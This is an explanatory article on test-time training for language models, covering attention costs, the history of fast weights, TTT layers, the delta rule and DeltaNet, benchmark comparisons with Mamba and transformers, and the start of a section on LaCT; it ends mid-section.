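# Test-time training and the transformer: does reaching powerful AI depend on a new architecture?

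## How a standard transformer is trained and run, and what test-time training changes

Test-time training (TTT) is a family of methods that update some of a model's weights while it is in use, by training on the input it is given. Weights are the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output, and a large model has billions of them. In most language models, the weights stay fixed once development ends. Most of those models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier in the text, and MLP layers process each position in the text separately.

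Researchers disagree about whether powerful AI, meaning roughly systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, requires a new architecture. Some expect transformers to get there with more data and computing. Others think a network with fixed weights will always lack something, above all the ability to keep learning while in use, and that a different design has to supply it. TTT doesn't fit neatly into either view, because some versions replace the attention layer while others keep the transformer as it is and change only when it learns.

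### From pre-training to frozen weights

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous quantity of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. If the model assigns that token a probability of 1 in 50, the loss is about 3.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss and is easier to picture. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

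Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a model with a single weight $w = 1$ that outputs $w$ but should output 3 has a squared error of 4, and the slope of the error is $-4$. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 and the error drops to 2.56. Pre-training repeats this with billions of weights over trillions of tokens. Test-time training uses the same operation while the model is in use, on far less data.

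Fine-tuning then continues gradient descent on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, such as model conversations or very long documents. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model produces its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may come from human preferences or from a program that checks the result. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes reinforcement learning with scoring by program as the laboratories' main research bet, which is that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments should produce general problem-solving skill.

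The weights are frozen after training. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the online publication Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights. The article also warns that changing them can cause what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network stores its knowledge across all its weights, so new training tends to overwrite what was there. Freezing the weights is also convenient because one copy can serve everybody. New information reaches a frozen model through its next version or through the text in its prompt.

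### Attention, and what it costs to remember everything

The text a model has in front of it is its context. To use it, an attention layer multiplies its internal representation of each token by three learned matrices and gets three vectors: a key, which works like the label on a file; a value, which is the content of the file; and a query, which encodes what to look for. The layer compares the query of the newest token with the key of every token up to that point, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the correspondingly weighted average of the values. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output at position $t$ is

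$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r}}$$

If two tokens are stored and their match scores are 2 and 0, the first token's value gets a weight of 0.88 and the second's gets 0.12. When one old token matches well, the output can therefore consist almost entirely of that token's value, even if the token is very far back.

The layer needs every old key and value again at each new step, so it keeps them in a list, the KV cache, which grows by one entry per token. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe this arrangement, full attention, as a design for nearly lossless recall, and the price follows directly from the design. At 128,000 tokens of context the layer compares each new token with 16 times as many stored tokens as at 8,000. Over the reading of a whole document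 the effect compounds: a text 16 times as long needs about 256 times as many comparisons. (The running time of the whole model grows by less, because the MLP layers do the same work per token at any length.)

There are two standard ways to cap the bill. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with a fixed number of the most recent ones, say the last 8,000, and drops older entries from the cache. A recurrent layer keeps no list at all. It compresses everything read so far into a state of fixed size, and each new token modifies that state:

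$$s_t = \sigma(A s_{t-1} + B x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the new token's vector, $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The state is no larger after 128,000 tokens than after 8,000, and neither is the work per token. But sixteen times as much text now has to fit into the same space, and whatever the update leaves out is gone. Hybrid models mix recurrent and attention layers to get some of both.

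*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law study, which found that LSTMs, then the leading recurrent networks, could not scale as transformers did or use long context effectively. The paper describes every layer that reads a sequence as having a state, a rule for updating it and a rule for producing output from it. In attention, the state is a growing list and the update appends an entry. In an ordinary recurrent layer, the state is a vector or matrix and the update is a fixed formula. TTT proposes using a model's weights as the state and a step of training as the update.

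### Training on the input itself

In symbols, the update is the familiar step of gradient descent, taken while the model reads:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Here $W$ is the set of weights that change (usually a small part of the model), $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\ell$ is a loss that the model can compute from the input alone. Inputs come without answers when the model is in use, so the loss has to be self-supervised, with the model predicting the next token of the prompt or reconstructing one part of the input from another. Tandon and colleagues define TTT as any training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test instance. In many versions, the changed weights return to their starting values before the next, unrelated input.

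Test-time training (TTT) updates the model's weights, which distinguishes it from several other processes that happen during or after deployment and are easily confused with it. In in-context learning, a model with frozen weights picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt and holds it in the KV cache (whether attention performs something equivalent to training internally is a separate debate). In longer reasoning, a model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more computation with the same weights. *Sensi* (2026), a paper about a game-playing agent, explains these distinctions clearly and adds a case in which knowledge persists without a weight update. The agent stores what it finds out in an external database, and its software inserts that material into the context at every turn. Its knowledge lasts for hundreds of turns although its parameters stay frozen,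 so persistent knowledge alone does not show that a system uses TTT.

Periodic fine-tuning also updates a deployed model's weights, but TTT updates them using each user's own data. Tandon and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose developers retrain it every hour on fresh news. The chatbot changes over time, but at any given moment it is the same model for every user and every problem. Under TTT, two users with different documents temporarily have different weights.

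The boundary between TTT and continual learning, which means learning that goes on after deployment and keeps what came before, is the least firm. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, places TTT between ordinary offline training and methods that refine answers with frozen weights. It describes variants that turn reasoning traces into small lasting memories, or that give the model a periodic "sleep" phase to move recent experience into long-term weights. A version of TTT that never resets is already a form of continual learning. Most TTT systems built so far do reset, and success at reading one long document is not evidence that a model can accumulate skills over months.

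### The inner loop and the outer loop

Ordinary pre-training doesn't prepare a network for a few steps of training on a prompt, so a network that predicts text very well can still respond poorly to them. Many TTT systems therefore nest one training process inside another. The inner loop updates some of the model's weights while it reads a single input. The outer loop runs before release and trains the rest of the model, and often the starting values of those weights, so that the inner loop works well.

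| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Whenever the model reads an input, including at use | Before release |
| One piece of data | A token, or a chunk of tokens | A whole sequence |
| Training set | The sequence in front of the model | A large collection of sequences |
| What it changes | The fast weights | Their starting values and the remaining weights |
| What it minimises | A self-supervised loss on the input | Next-token loss after the inner loop's updates |

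The last row holds the important point. Write $\ell_t(W)$ for the next-token loss at position $t$ with weights $W$. A developer who ignores the inner loop minimises the average of $\ell_t(W_0)$, the loss with the starting weights. The outer loop instead minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

in which the weights that predict token $t$ have already learned from the tokens before it. Since each $W_{t-1}$ is itself the product of gradient steps, the outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Earlier work in that field usually had an inner loop that learned from an entire dataset, and Sun and colleagues note, in their 2024 paper, that the outer loop then needs a large collection of datasets, which is hard to assemble. If each sequence counts as a dataset, ordinary text supplies as many as anyone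 could want.

*Select-TTT* (2026) identifies two practical obstacles to TTT. First, when TTT uses special recurrent layers in place of attention, the model must be pre-trained from scratch, which is expensive. Second, the updates are sequential. Step $t$ cannot begin until step $t-1$ has finished, but the chips that run these models are fast only when they do many things at once. The usual remedy is to take one step per chunk of tokens, which means the weights lag slightly behind the text.

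### Where the idea came from

The components of test-time training (TTT) are decades old. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave each connection in a small network a slow weight for long-term knowledge and a fast weight that decayed towards zero. The sum of the two determined the connection's effect. They trained the network on 100 random associations between strings of ten bits, then on 5 new ones, which damaged the old memories. When they retrained it on only some of the old associations, the others recovered almost as well in the early stages, even when the rehearsed portion was just 10 per cent. The fast weights had temporarily cancelled the damage, and once they decayed the new associations would return. The rehearsal used the correct answers, unlike current TTT. TTT keeps the paper's idea of a temporary overlay on permanent knowledge and the term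 "fast weights", which now means the weights that the inner loop changes.

In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) had a network learn to control fast weights. A slow network reads each input and outputs weight changes for a second, fast network, which serves as the short-term memory. In one experiment, a simulated driver parks in one of three slots and must find the car later, after a period of random distracting signals. Within 6,000 time steps, the slow network had learned to create a strong temporary link between the query unit ("where is my car?") and the right slot. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) presents the scheme as an alternative to recurrent networks, with the advantage that a single weight, rather than a whole unit, can hold a piece of temporary information. One variant computed each weight change as a product of two outputs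 of the slow network, a form also used by linear attention, a modern recurrent layer. When the system is used, the slow network outputs the weight changes directly, without minimising a loss. Tandon and colleagues therefore treat TTT as the special case of fast weights that has an explicit learning problem.

A separate line of work came from statistics. Local learning, which Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik described in 1992, has roots in the locally weighted regression of the 1970s. Once the test input is known, the method finds the most similar training examples, trains a model on them and then predicts. A straight line fits a curve badly overall but well over a short stretch, so even a simple model can follow a complicated pattern if it only has to be accurate near one input. Much of TTT rests on the same reasoning, since a model adapted to the current input doesn't have to handle every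 other possible input, as a fixed model does.

Test-time training for language descends directly from dynamic evaluation, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues proposed in 2010. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) was the first thorough study of the method. It splits the test text into short segments (five words each in the word-level tests). The model predicts a segment, is updated with a gradient step on the resulting loss, and moves on to the next, so it never trains on a word before predicting it. An extra term gently pulls the weights back towards their original values, so that old adjustments fade. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, dynamic evaluation lowered the perplexity of a strong recurrent model from 66.1 to 44.3, a drop of about 0.4 in loss.

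That is a very large gain for a method that adds no new layer, but a good part of it comes from repetition, because the articles come in their original order and words that have appeared once tend to appear again. A simple cache that raised the probability of words seen in similar contexts had already brought nearly the same base model from 65.8 to 52.0 without changing any weights. Gradient steps improved on the cache. The same group soon applied the method to pre-trained transformers in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019). Neither version had an outer loop that prepared the model for its updates.

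The name "test-time training" comes from computer vision. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted image classifiers to cope with pictures unlike their training data, such as noisy or blurred ones. Their network had a shared trunk and two branches, one to recognise the object and one to tell whether the image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human label. Given a test image, the method takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task, which change the trunk, then classifies the image and discards the changes. An online version keeps the changes and takes one step per new image.

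The study included a useful control that many later studies omitted, a network trained on both tasks but frozen at use. On video frames from seven classes of object, the plain classifier scored 41.4 per cent, the frozen two-task network 42.4, and TTT 45.2, so the updates at use accounted for 2.8 of the 3.8 points gained. The gains varied by class. Accuracy rose from 15.5 to 21.6 per cent on dogs and from 66.7 to 77.8 on ships, but cars and aeroplanes did not improve over the frozen network. The self-supervised task was to tell which way up an image is, which does little to help identify an aeroplane. Training on the input helps when the self-supervised task and the real task require similar changes to the weights, and the choice of inner-loop loss has since been a main difference among TTT methods.

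### Three sizes of novelty, and three questions

Strictly, a network's architecture is its layers and the way they connect. It doesn't include the data, the training objective or when training happens, though people use "new architecture" for many kinds of departure from the standard recipe. Proposals are easier to understand when sorted by how much of that recipe they change.

The smallest change is to replace attention with a recurrent layer or a TTT layer. Only this change creates a new architecture in the strict sense, but developers still train and deploy the network in the usual way, so an outside observer may see no difference.

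Test-time training changes when a model learns more than it changes the model's layers, which can stay the same. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, uses a matrix already present in every standard MLP block as its fast weights, so an existing model can learn during use without a redesign. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) applied a related method to four released models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and report gains of 2.9 to 4.1 points on RULER, a set of long-context tests. The gains are modest and the models are small by current standards, but the results show that an off-the-shelf transformer can benefit from weight updates during use.

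The largest change is a new objective or paradigm, which also changes the purpose of the system's learning and how it gets its data. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports on one such proposal, made in March 2026 by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They want a system with one component that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that decides when to use each, instead of relying on engineers to collect the data and rebuild the model. Such a system may or may not contain transformers.

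TTT layers change both the architecture and when the model learns, so we can't tell from a result alone which change caused it. This matters for each of the questions people have in mind when they ask whether AI needs a new architecture.

One question is whether a new architecture is necessary because transformers cannot reach some capability at any feasible scale. A failure of current models cannot settle this, because the next model may succeed. Weight updates may also turn out to be unnecessary. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes how optimists respond to the claim that workers need six months on the job to become useful. They reply that a model might hold those six months in its context window.

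Another question is whether a new architecture delivers the same capability with less computing. It probably does for very long contexts, where a standard transformer's KV cache grows large, provided that compression keeps the information the task needs. The computing used to train a model and the computing used to run it have to be counted separately, since a method can reduce one while increasing the other.

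Even if powerful AI doesn't require a new architecture, one could bring it sooner by removing an expense that was holding progress back. It would make little difference to the date if the bottleneck were data or good training tasks. If powerful AI does require a new architecture, that would delay it only until someone found one.

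## TTT layers: a recurrent memory that is itself a trained model

In July 2024, Sun and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer whose memory is the weights of a small neural network, trained as the layer processes text. The idea comes from pre-training, where gradient descent compresses an enormous corpus into a fixed number of weights and often captures how different parts relate to one another. Gradient descent might therefore also be a good way to compress one long document.

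A TTT layer has to compress a great deal. If each key and each value consists of 256 numbers, full attention stores 512 numbers per token, or about 16.8 million after 32,768 tokens. A square matrix that turns keys into values holds 65,536 numbers at any length, which is 256 times fewer than attention stores after 32,768 tokens. How useful the layer is therefore depends on what its updates preserve.

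### What happens when a token arrives

The layer multiplies the token's vector $x_t$ by three learned matrices, $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$, to get a key, a value and a query, just as attention does. The memory $f$, with its current weights $W_{t-1}$, then predicts the value from the key. The loss is the squared distance between that prediction and the actual value:

$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t \rVert^2$$

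One gradient step on this loss turns $W_{t-1}$ into $W_t$. The layer then applies the updated memory to the query, and the result is its output for that token:

$$z_t = f(\theta_Q x_t; W_t)$$

Researchers call this objective KV binding because it trains the memory to return a value when it receives the matching key. Language models constantly need this kind of recall. If a story has mentioned "Ottoline Brandreth" once, the model should recall the surname after the next "Ottoline", even if the name never appeared in the training data. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) cites earlier findings that a layer's ability to recall in this way correlates strongly with how well it models language.

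The key and the value come from the same token, so the inner loop doesn't train the memory to predict the next token, and a low inner loss isn't valuable in itself. The simplest version of the task was to reconstruct a token from a corrupted copy. Sun and colleagues instead made the task adjustable through the three matrices, which determine what the memory has to learn. The outer loop trains these matrices so that learning it helps the whole network predict the next token. In a network with 125 million parameters, one gradient step lowered the inner loss on the current token, though not to zero, and the advantage over the starting weights grew as the layer processed more tokens.

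The inner loop changes only $W$. The outer loop trains the starting weights $W_0$, the three matrices, a vector $\theta_{\text{lr}}$ that sets the step size for each token, and the rest of the network. A token with nothing worth storing can get a step close to zero.

The paper tests two kinds of memory. In TTT-Linear, the memory is a single square matrix. In TTT-MLP, it is a two-layer network whose middle layer is four times as wide as its input, so it has eight times as many weights as the memory in TTT-Linear. Both versions normalise the memory's output and add the input back to it, which keeps the inner training stable.

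### Storing two entries in one matrix

A plain matrix, with $f(k) = Wk$, is enough to show what the gradient steps do. The gradient of the squared error is $2(Wk - v)k^\top$, so with a step size of 0.5 the update is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The part in brackets is the error, meaning the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. Linear attention leaves out the subtraction and stores the whole value:

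$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The memory starts empty, with $W_0 = 0$, and the layer first stores $v_1$ under the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$. The empty memory returns zero, so the delta rule and linear attention both give $W_1 = v_1 k_1^\top$. The layer then stores $v_2$ under $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, but they overlap, with $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.6$, so the memory returns $0.6\,v_1$ for $k_2$ before the layer stores $v_2$. The delta rule subtracts this and stores $v_2 - 0.6\,v_1$, while linear attention stores $v_2$.

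With the delta rule, a query equal to $k_2$ returns $0.6\,v_1 + (v_2 - 0.6\,v_1) = v_2$, which is correct. A query equal to $k_1$ returns $v_1 + 0.6\,(v_2 - 0.6\,v_1) = 0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ instead of $v_1$, because adding the new entry changed the output for the old key.

| Query | Linear attention | Delta rule | Best-fitting matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ (should return $v_1$) | $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ | $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ | $v_1$ |
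| $k_2$ (should return $v_2$) | $0.6\,v_1 + v_2$ | $v_2$ | $v_2$ |

The delta rule doesn't protect the old entry any better than linear attention. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared error on $k_1$ is 0.49 with the delta rule and 0.36 with linear attention. The delta rule still has the lower total error, 0.49 against 0.72, because it makes no error on $k_2$. Its advantage is clearest when a text revises an earlier fact. If a door is locked on page 3 and unlocked on page 90, the same key may come with a new value. The delta rule then returns the new value, while linear attention returns the sum of the two.

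The last column of the table gives the results for the best-fitting matrix, which fits both entries perfectly. This small memory therefore had room for both, but a single step per token didn't reach that matrix. Alternating between the two entries would reach it, since each further round shrinks the remaining errors to 36 per cent of their previous size, but a recurrent layer reads each token only once.

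In longer texts, the memory runs out of space. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out that if each key consists of $d$ numbers, at most $d$ keys can all be perpendicular to one another. Beyond that, entries overlap and cause retrieval errors. The paper also shows that, apart from a normalising term, linear attention is the same as Schmidhuber's fast-weight scheme. To let the memory correct old entries, Schlag and colleagues replaced the running sum with the delta rule and had the network choose a "write strength" between 0 and 1 for each token. This design became DeltaNet. According to an overview of the field, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), it has consistently outperformed the purely additive rule.

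The lengths of the keys matter too. If a key had length 2 instead of 1, the step in the example would overshoot, leaving an error three times as large in the opposite direction. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore rescales every key to length 1. At full write strength, the update then erases what the memory held in the direction of the new key and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. Earlier versions of DeltaNet scaled the keys so that their entries added to 1. In a model with 340 million parameters, changing only the scaling lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 31.12 to 28.03.

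### Why the layer learns in groups of 16 tokens

The delta rule has to process tokens in order, because each error depends on the weights after the previous token's update. If every token's gradient used the starting weights $W_0$ instead, the layer could calculate all the gradients in parallel. This is batch gradient descent, and it moves the memory only one gradient step from $W_0$, however long the text is. It hurts quality because no update accounts for what earlier ones stored. In the example, $W_0$ is zero, so the predicted value for $k_2$ is also zero and the layer stores all of $v_2$. The result is the same as linear attention, including the interference.

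As a compromise, Sun and colleagues divide the text into mini-batches of 16 tokens and compute every gradient in a mini-batch from the weights at the end of the previous one. The output for each token still includes the updates from earlier tokens in its own mini-batch. Two tokens in the same mini-batch can interfere with each other as they would in linear attention, but each new mini-batch corrects for everything before it. A text of 2,048 tokens therefore gets 128 successive steps. In a 125-million-parameter model, reducing the batch size from 2,048 tokens to 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. Even smaller batches lowered it further but took longer.

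Parallel gradients don't make the layer fast on their own. Each token's gradient is a matrix as large as the memory itself, and calculating these matrices one by one uses the hardware badly. The fastest units on Nvidia's A100, for example, can only multiply one 16 × 16 matrix by another. The paper's solution, which it calls the dual form, never writes out the individual gradients. For a plain matrix memory, let the columns of $K$, $V$ and $Q$ hold the keys, values and queries of one mini-batch, and let $W_0$ now stand for the weights at the start of that mini-batch. Then

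$$E = W_0 K - V, \qquad W_{16} = W_0 - 2\eta\, E K^\top, \qquad Z = W_0 Q - 2\eta\, E\, \text{mask}(K^\top Q)$$

$E$ contains all 16 errors, $W_{16}$ is the memory at the end of the mini-batch, and $Z$ contains all 16 outputs. The mask sets entries to zero wherever a later token would influence an earlier output. These matrix products give the same results as the step-by-step version, and training with them was more than five times as fast on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The product $K^\top Q$ is a table of matches between keys and queries, so inside each mini-batch the layer performs something very close to attention without the exponential. The table grows with the square of the mini-batch size, which is another reason to keep mini-batches small.

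With a linear memory, the compromise turns out to be unnecessary. Yang and colleagues found a way to run the delta rule in parallel with a full update after every token. They write the memory as a sum $\sum_i u_i k_i^\top$, where each $u_i$ is the part of the value that the memory didn't already predict:

$$u_t = \beta_t \Big( v_t - \sum_{i<t} u_i\,(k_i \cdot k_t) \Big)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the write strength. In the worked example, $u_1 = v_1$ and $u_2 = v_2 - 0.6\,v_1$. Each $u_t$ depends only on earlier ones, so the equations for a stretch of text form a triangular system that a chip can solve mostly with matrix products. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) still starts from this method. The method requires a linear memory, so it doesn't carry over to TTT-MLP, whose gradients depend on the current weights in a more complicated way. Using a network as the memory therefore means giving up either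 some speed or some accuracy in the updates.

### Linear attention, DeltaNet and self-attention as special cases

The choice of memory and the way it learns together define a whole family of layers, and several well-known ones belong to it.

| Layer | What the memory is | How it takes in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | A matrix that starts at zero | All gradients at the starting weights, step size 0.5 |
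| DeltaNet | A matrix | One gradient step per token, with a learned step size |
| TTT-Linear | A matrix, with normalisation and the input added back | Gradients at the weights from the previous mini-batch of 16 |
| TTT-MLP | A two-layer network, with the same additions | The same |
| Self-attention | A list of every key and value | Adds an entry to the list |

Linear attention follows from taking every gradient at $W_0 = 0$, where the gradient for token $s$ is $-2\,v_s k_s^\top$. Adding up the descent steps with a step size of 0.5 gives $W_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s k_s^\top$, the running sum that defines linear attention. Yang and colleagues describe the difference from DeltaNet in terms of the loss. DeltaNet's squared error produces a larger correction when the prediction is further off, while linear attention uses a simpler loss, $-\,(Wk)\cdot v$, whose gradient doesn't depend on the current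 prediction.

Self-attention fits in through a classical method from statistics, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. This method fits no weights. It keeps all the training examples, and when a new input arrives it averages their answers, giving more weight to the examples most similar to that input:

$$f(q) = \frac{\sum_s \kappa(k_s, q)\, v_s}{\sum_s \kappa(k_s, q)}$$

If the similarity $\kappa(k, q)$ is $e^{k \cdot q}$, this is exactly the formula for attention.

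The exponential lets attention get around the interference in the worked example. With a query equal to $k_2$, attention gives $v_1$ a weight of 0.40 and $v_2$ a weight of 0.60, which is not much better. But a query ten times as long in the same direction gives $v_2$ a weight of 0.98. With linear attention, the longer query returns $6\,v_1 + 10\,v_2$, the same mixture at ten times the size. Attention can separate similar keys at retrieval because it still has both entries in their original form, whereas a matrix memory has already mixed them.

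Wang and colleagues extend the family further. In their account, each of these layers looks for a function $m$ that approximately minimises

$$\sum_{i \le t} \gamma_i\, \lVert v_i - m(k_i) \rVert^2$$

A designer chooses the weight $\gamma_i$ of each past token, the kind of function $m$ can be, and the procedure for finding $m$. Layers that gradually discount older tokens also fit this framework. On this account, linear attention does worse than its relatives because it ignores correlations between tokens, such as the overlap of 0.6 between the two keys in the worked example.

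A framework this broad stretches the word "training", since adding an entry to a list doesn't update any weights by gradient descent. Self-attention is therefore not TTT in the ordinary sense, and the equivalence doesn't imply that the other layers can match it. But it does make TTT layers look less like a break with the transformer. (Researchers later found that a common form of TTT reduces to linear attention more generally.) Sun and colleagues went from linear attention to TTT-Linear through a short series of changes and measured perplexity after each one, using 125-million-parameter models:

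| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, in the form equivalent to TTT | 15.23 |
| Learn the starting weights | 15.27 |
| Normalise the memory's output and add the input back | 14.05 |
| Mini-batches of 16 instead of one batch of 2,048 | 12.35 |
| Learn the step size | 11.99 |
| Add short convolutions, as in Mamba | 11.09 |

Learning the starting weights made results slightly worse by itself, but the later versions didn't train stably without it. The largest gain came from letting later updates correct earlier ones. The convolutions, filters that mix each token with its close neighbours, are unrelated to test-time training but account for more than a fifth of the total improvement. Adding the changes in a different order might have altered each one's share somewhat.

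### The 2024 comparison with Mamba and the transformer

Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of TTT layer in models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They compared them with a transformer based on Meta's Llama design and with Mamba, a recurrent model from 2023 whose state fades at a rate that depends on the input. Mamba was the obvious comparison at the time because it had matched strong transformers at small scale without a growing cache. They trained the largest transformer and TTT models on 26 billion tokens.

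With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer reached about the same perplexity for the same amount of training computation. TTT-MLP did slightly worse in larger training runs, because its better predictions didn't make up for the extra computation it needed. At 8,000 tokens, both TTT models were clearly ahead of Mamba, and on books they still led at 32,000. The transformer's perplexity at 8,000 tokens was good at every model size and perhaps the best of all. The case for TTT layers was therefore that they needed less computation than the transformer, and these results give no evidence that transformers had reached a limit.

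The best-known experiment measured perplexity at each position in a long text. Later tokens should be easier to predict because the model has more context, so a model that uses its context well should keep improving as it reads. The transformer, TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP all kept improving throughout 32,000 tokens of a book, while Mamba levelled off after about 16,000. TTT-MLP was worse than TTT-Linear early in the text and better later on, as one would expect if a larger memory helps only once there is enough to store. All the models used the same training computation as a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, although the transformer used 2.8 times as much computation when running.

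The result shows that a recurrent layer can keep benefiting from context beyond the point where Mamba stopped. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent is the reason, because the comparison changes both the size of the memory and the learning rule, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the 2024 version of the paper, Sun and colleagues note that TTT layers have larger hidden states than Mamba and say the layers make use of the extra capacity. There was also no clear trend for larger models, since the results didn't fall on the kind of straight line that researchers use for extrapolation, even for the transformer.

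A model can also have good average perplexity and still be weak at exact recall. The clearest evidence comes from DeltaNet, the closest relative of TTT-Linear. Yang and colleagues trained a version with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and compared it with models trained on the same data. The last three columns give percentage accuracy at extracting facts from web pages, extracting facts from PDF documents, and answering questions about a passage.

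| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Web pages | PDFs | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.85 | 66.6 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| Mamba | 17.06 | 41.4 | 6.2 | 35.2 |
| DeltaNet | 16.87 | 49.5 | 17.2 | 37.4 |
| DeltaNet with two full-attention layers | 16.55 | 71.0 | 29.8 | 43.0 |

DeltaNet and the transformer have nearly the same perplexity, but the transformer is 17 points better at extracting facts from web pages and 10 points better on PDFs. A model can guess most words in a text from the general topic and the last few sentences, so it can lose many exact details and still predict well on average. Two layers of full attention were enough to close the gap. The transformer's low score on passages doesn't fit this pattern. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a smoothly falling perplexity curve means TTT layers remember what a transformer would.

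### Speed, and what remained unsolved

A model that needs fewer arithmetic operations isn't always faster. On TPUs, one training step with 2,000 tokens of context took 0.27 seconds with TTT-Linear and 0.30 seconds with the transformer. Sun and colleagues wrote specialized GPU code for running the models but not for training them. On an A100 GPU, the transformer's time per token rose steadily with prompt length, while the other models' times stayed almost constant. TTT-Linear was about as fast as Mamba and, from 8,000 tokens, faster than the transformer. It also matched Mamba when generating text, and both were much faster than the transformer.

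TTT-MLP was far slower than TTT-Linear and Mamba when generating text, and its running time was much longer than its number of operations would suggest. The paper attributes this to memory traffic, the time a chip spends moving data instead of calculating with it.

In the 2024 version, Sun and colleagues described TTT-Linear as "already a practical building block for LLMs" and claimed in the abstract that both TTT models matched or exceeded their rivals. When they published the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, the abstract no longer included that claim or TTT-Linear's speed advantage over the transformer, although the experiments were the same. In the revised text, they acknowledge that earlier work on DeltaNet had already explored linear memories thoroughly, and they claim as their own contribution a method that works with any neural network as the memory. They concede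 that such memories can still be slow to run, and that they don't know whether anyone can fix this or find benefits that outweigh it. The most original part of the proposal was therefore not yet practical. Later designs such as Titans and LaCT tried larger memories and larger update steps.

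## Titans, LaCT and Nested Learning: larger memories and larger update steps

The memory traffic that slowed TTT-MLP came largely from its small updates. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 290 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a layer needs fewer operations per byte than that, the chip spends much of its time waiting. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, calculate this ratio for a memory that is an $h \times h$ matrix and processes $b$ tokens at a time:

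$$r = \frac{2h^2b}{2h^2 + 4hb} = \frac{hb}{h + 2b}$$

The numerator is the number of operations, and the denominator is the number of bytes in the matrix, the input tokens and the output. With $h = 768$ and batches of 16 tokens, the ratio is about 15, or 5 per cent of that required to keep an H100 busy. With batches of 2,048 tokens it is 323, which is enough.

Programmers can avoid much of the fetching with specialized code that keeps the fast weights in a small, fast store on the chip between updates. This works only if the weights fit there and different parts of the chip can update their shares almost independently, so the fast weights in earlier designs made up only 0.1 to 5 per cent of a model's parameters. Nearly all later designs kept KV binding as the inner objective but changed the size of the updates, how they compute each step from the gradient, or which tokens count towards the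 loss. TTT-E2E is an exception because it trains on the next token instead of KV binding.

### Thousands of tokens per update

Zhang and colleagues' LaCT (large-chunk test-time training) takes one update step every 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. With chunks of 4,096, a text of 32,768 tokens gets seven useful updates, because an update after the last chunk would come too late to help. With TTT-MLP's batches of 16 tokens, the same text would get about 2,000. LaCT reaches up to 70 per cent of an A100's peak speed with a few dozen lines of ordinary code.

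The disadvantage is that the memory can't pass information between tokens in the same chunk. LaCT therefore adds sliding-window attention as wide as the chunk, making it a hybrid model that uses attention for nearby text and fast weights for everything further back.

Faster updates leave room for a larger memory. LaCT uses a SwiGLU network, the kind of MLP found in many current language models:

$$f_W(x) = W_2\,[\,\text{SiLU}(W_1 x) \circ (W_3 x)\,]$$

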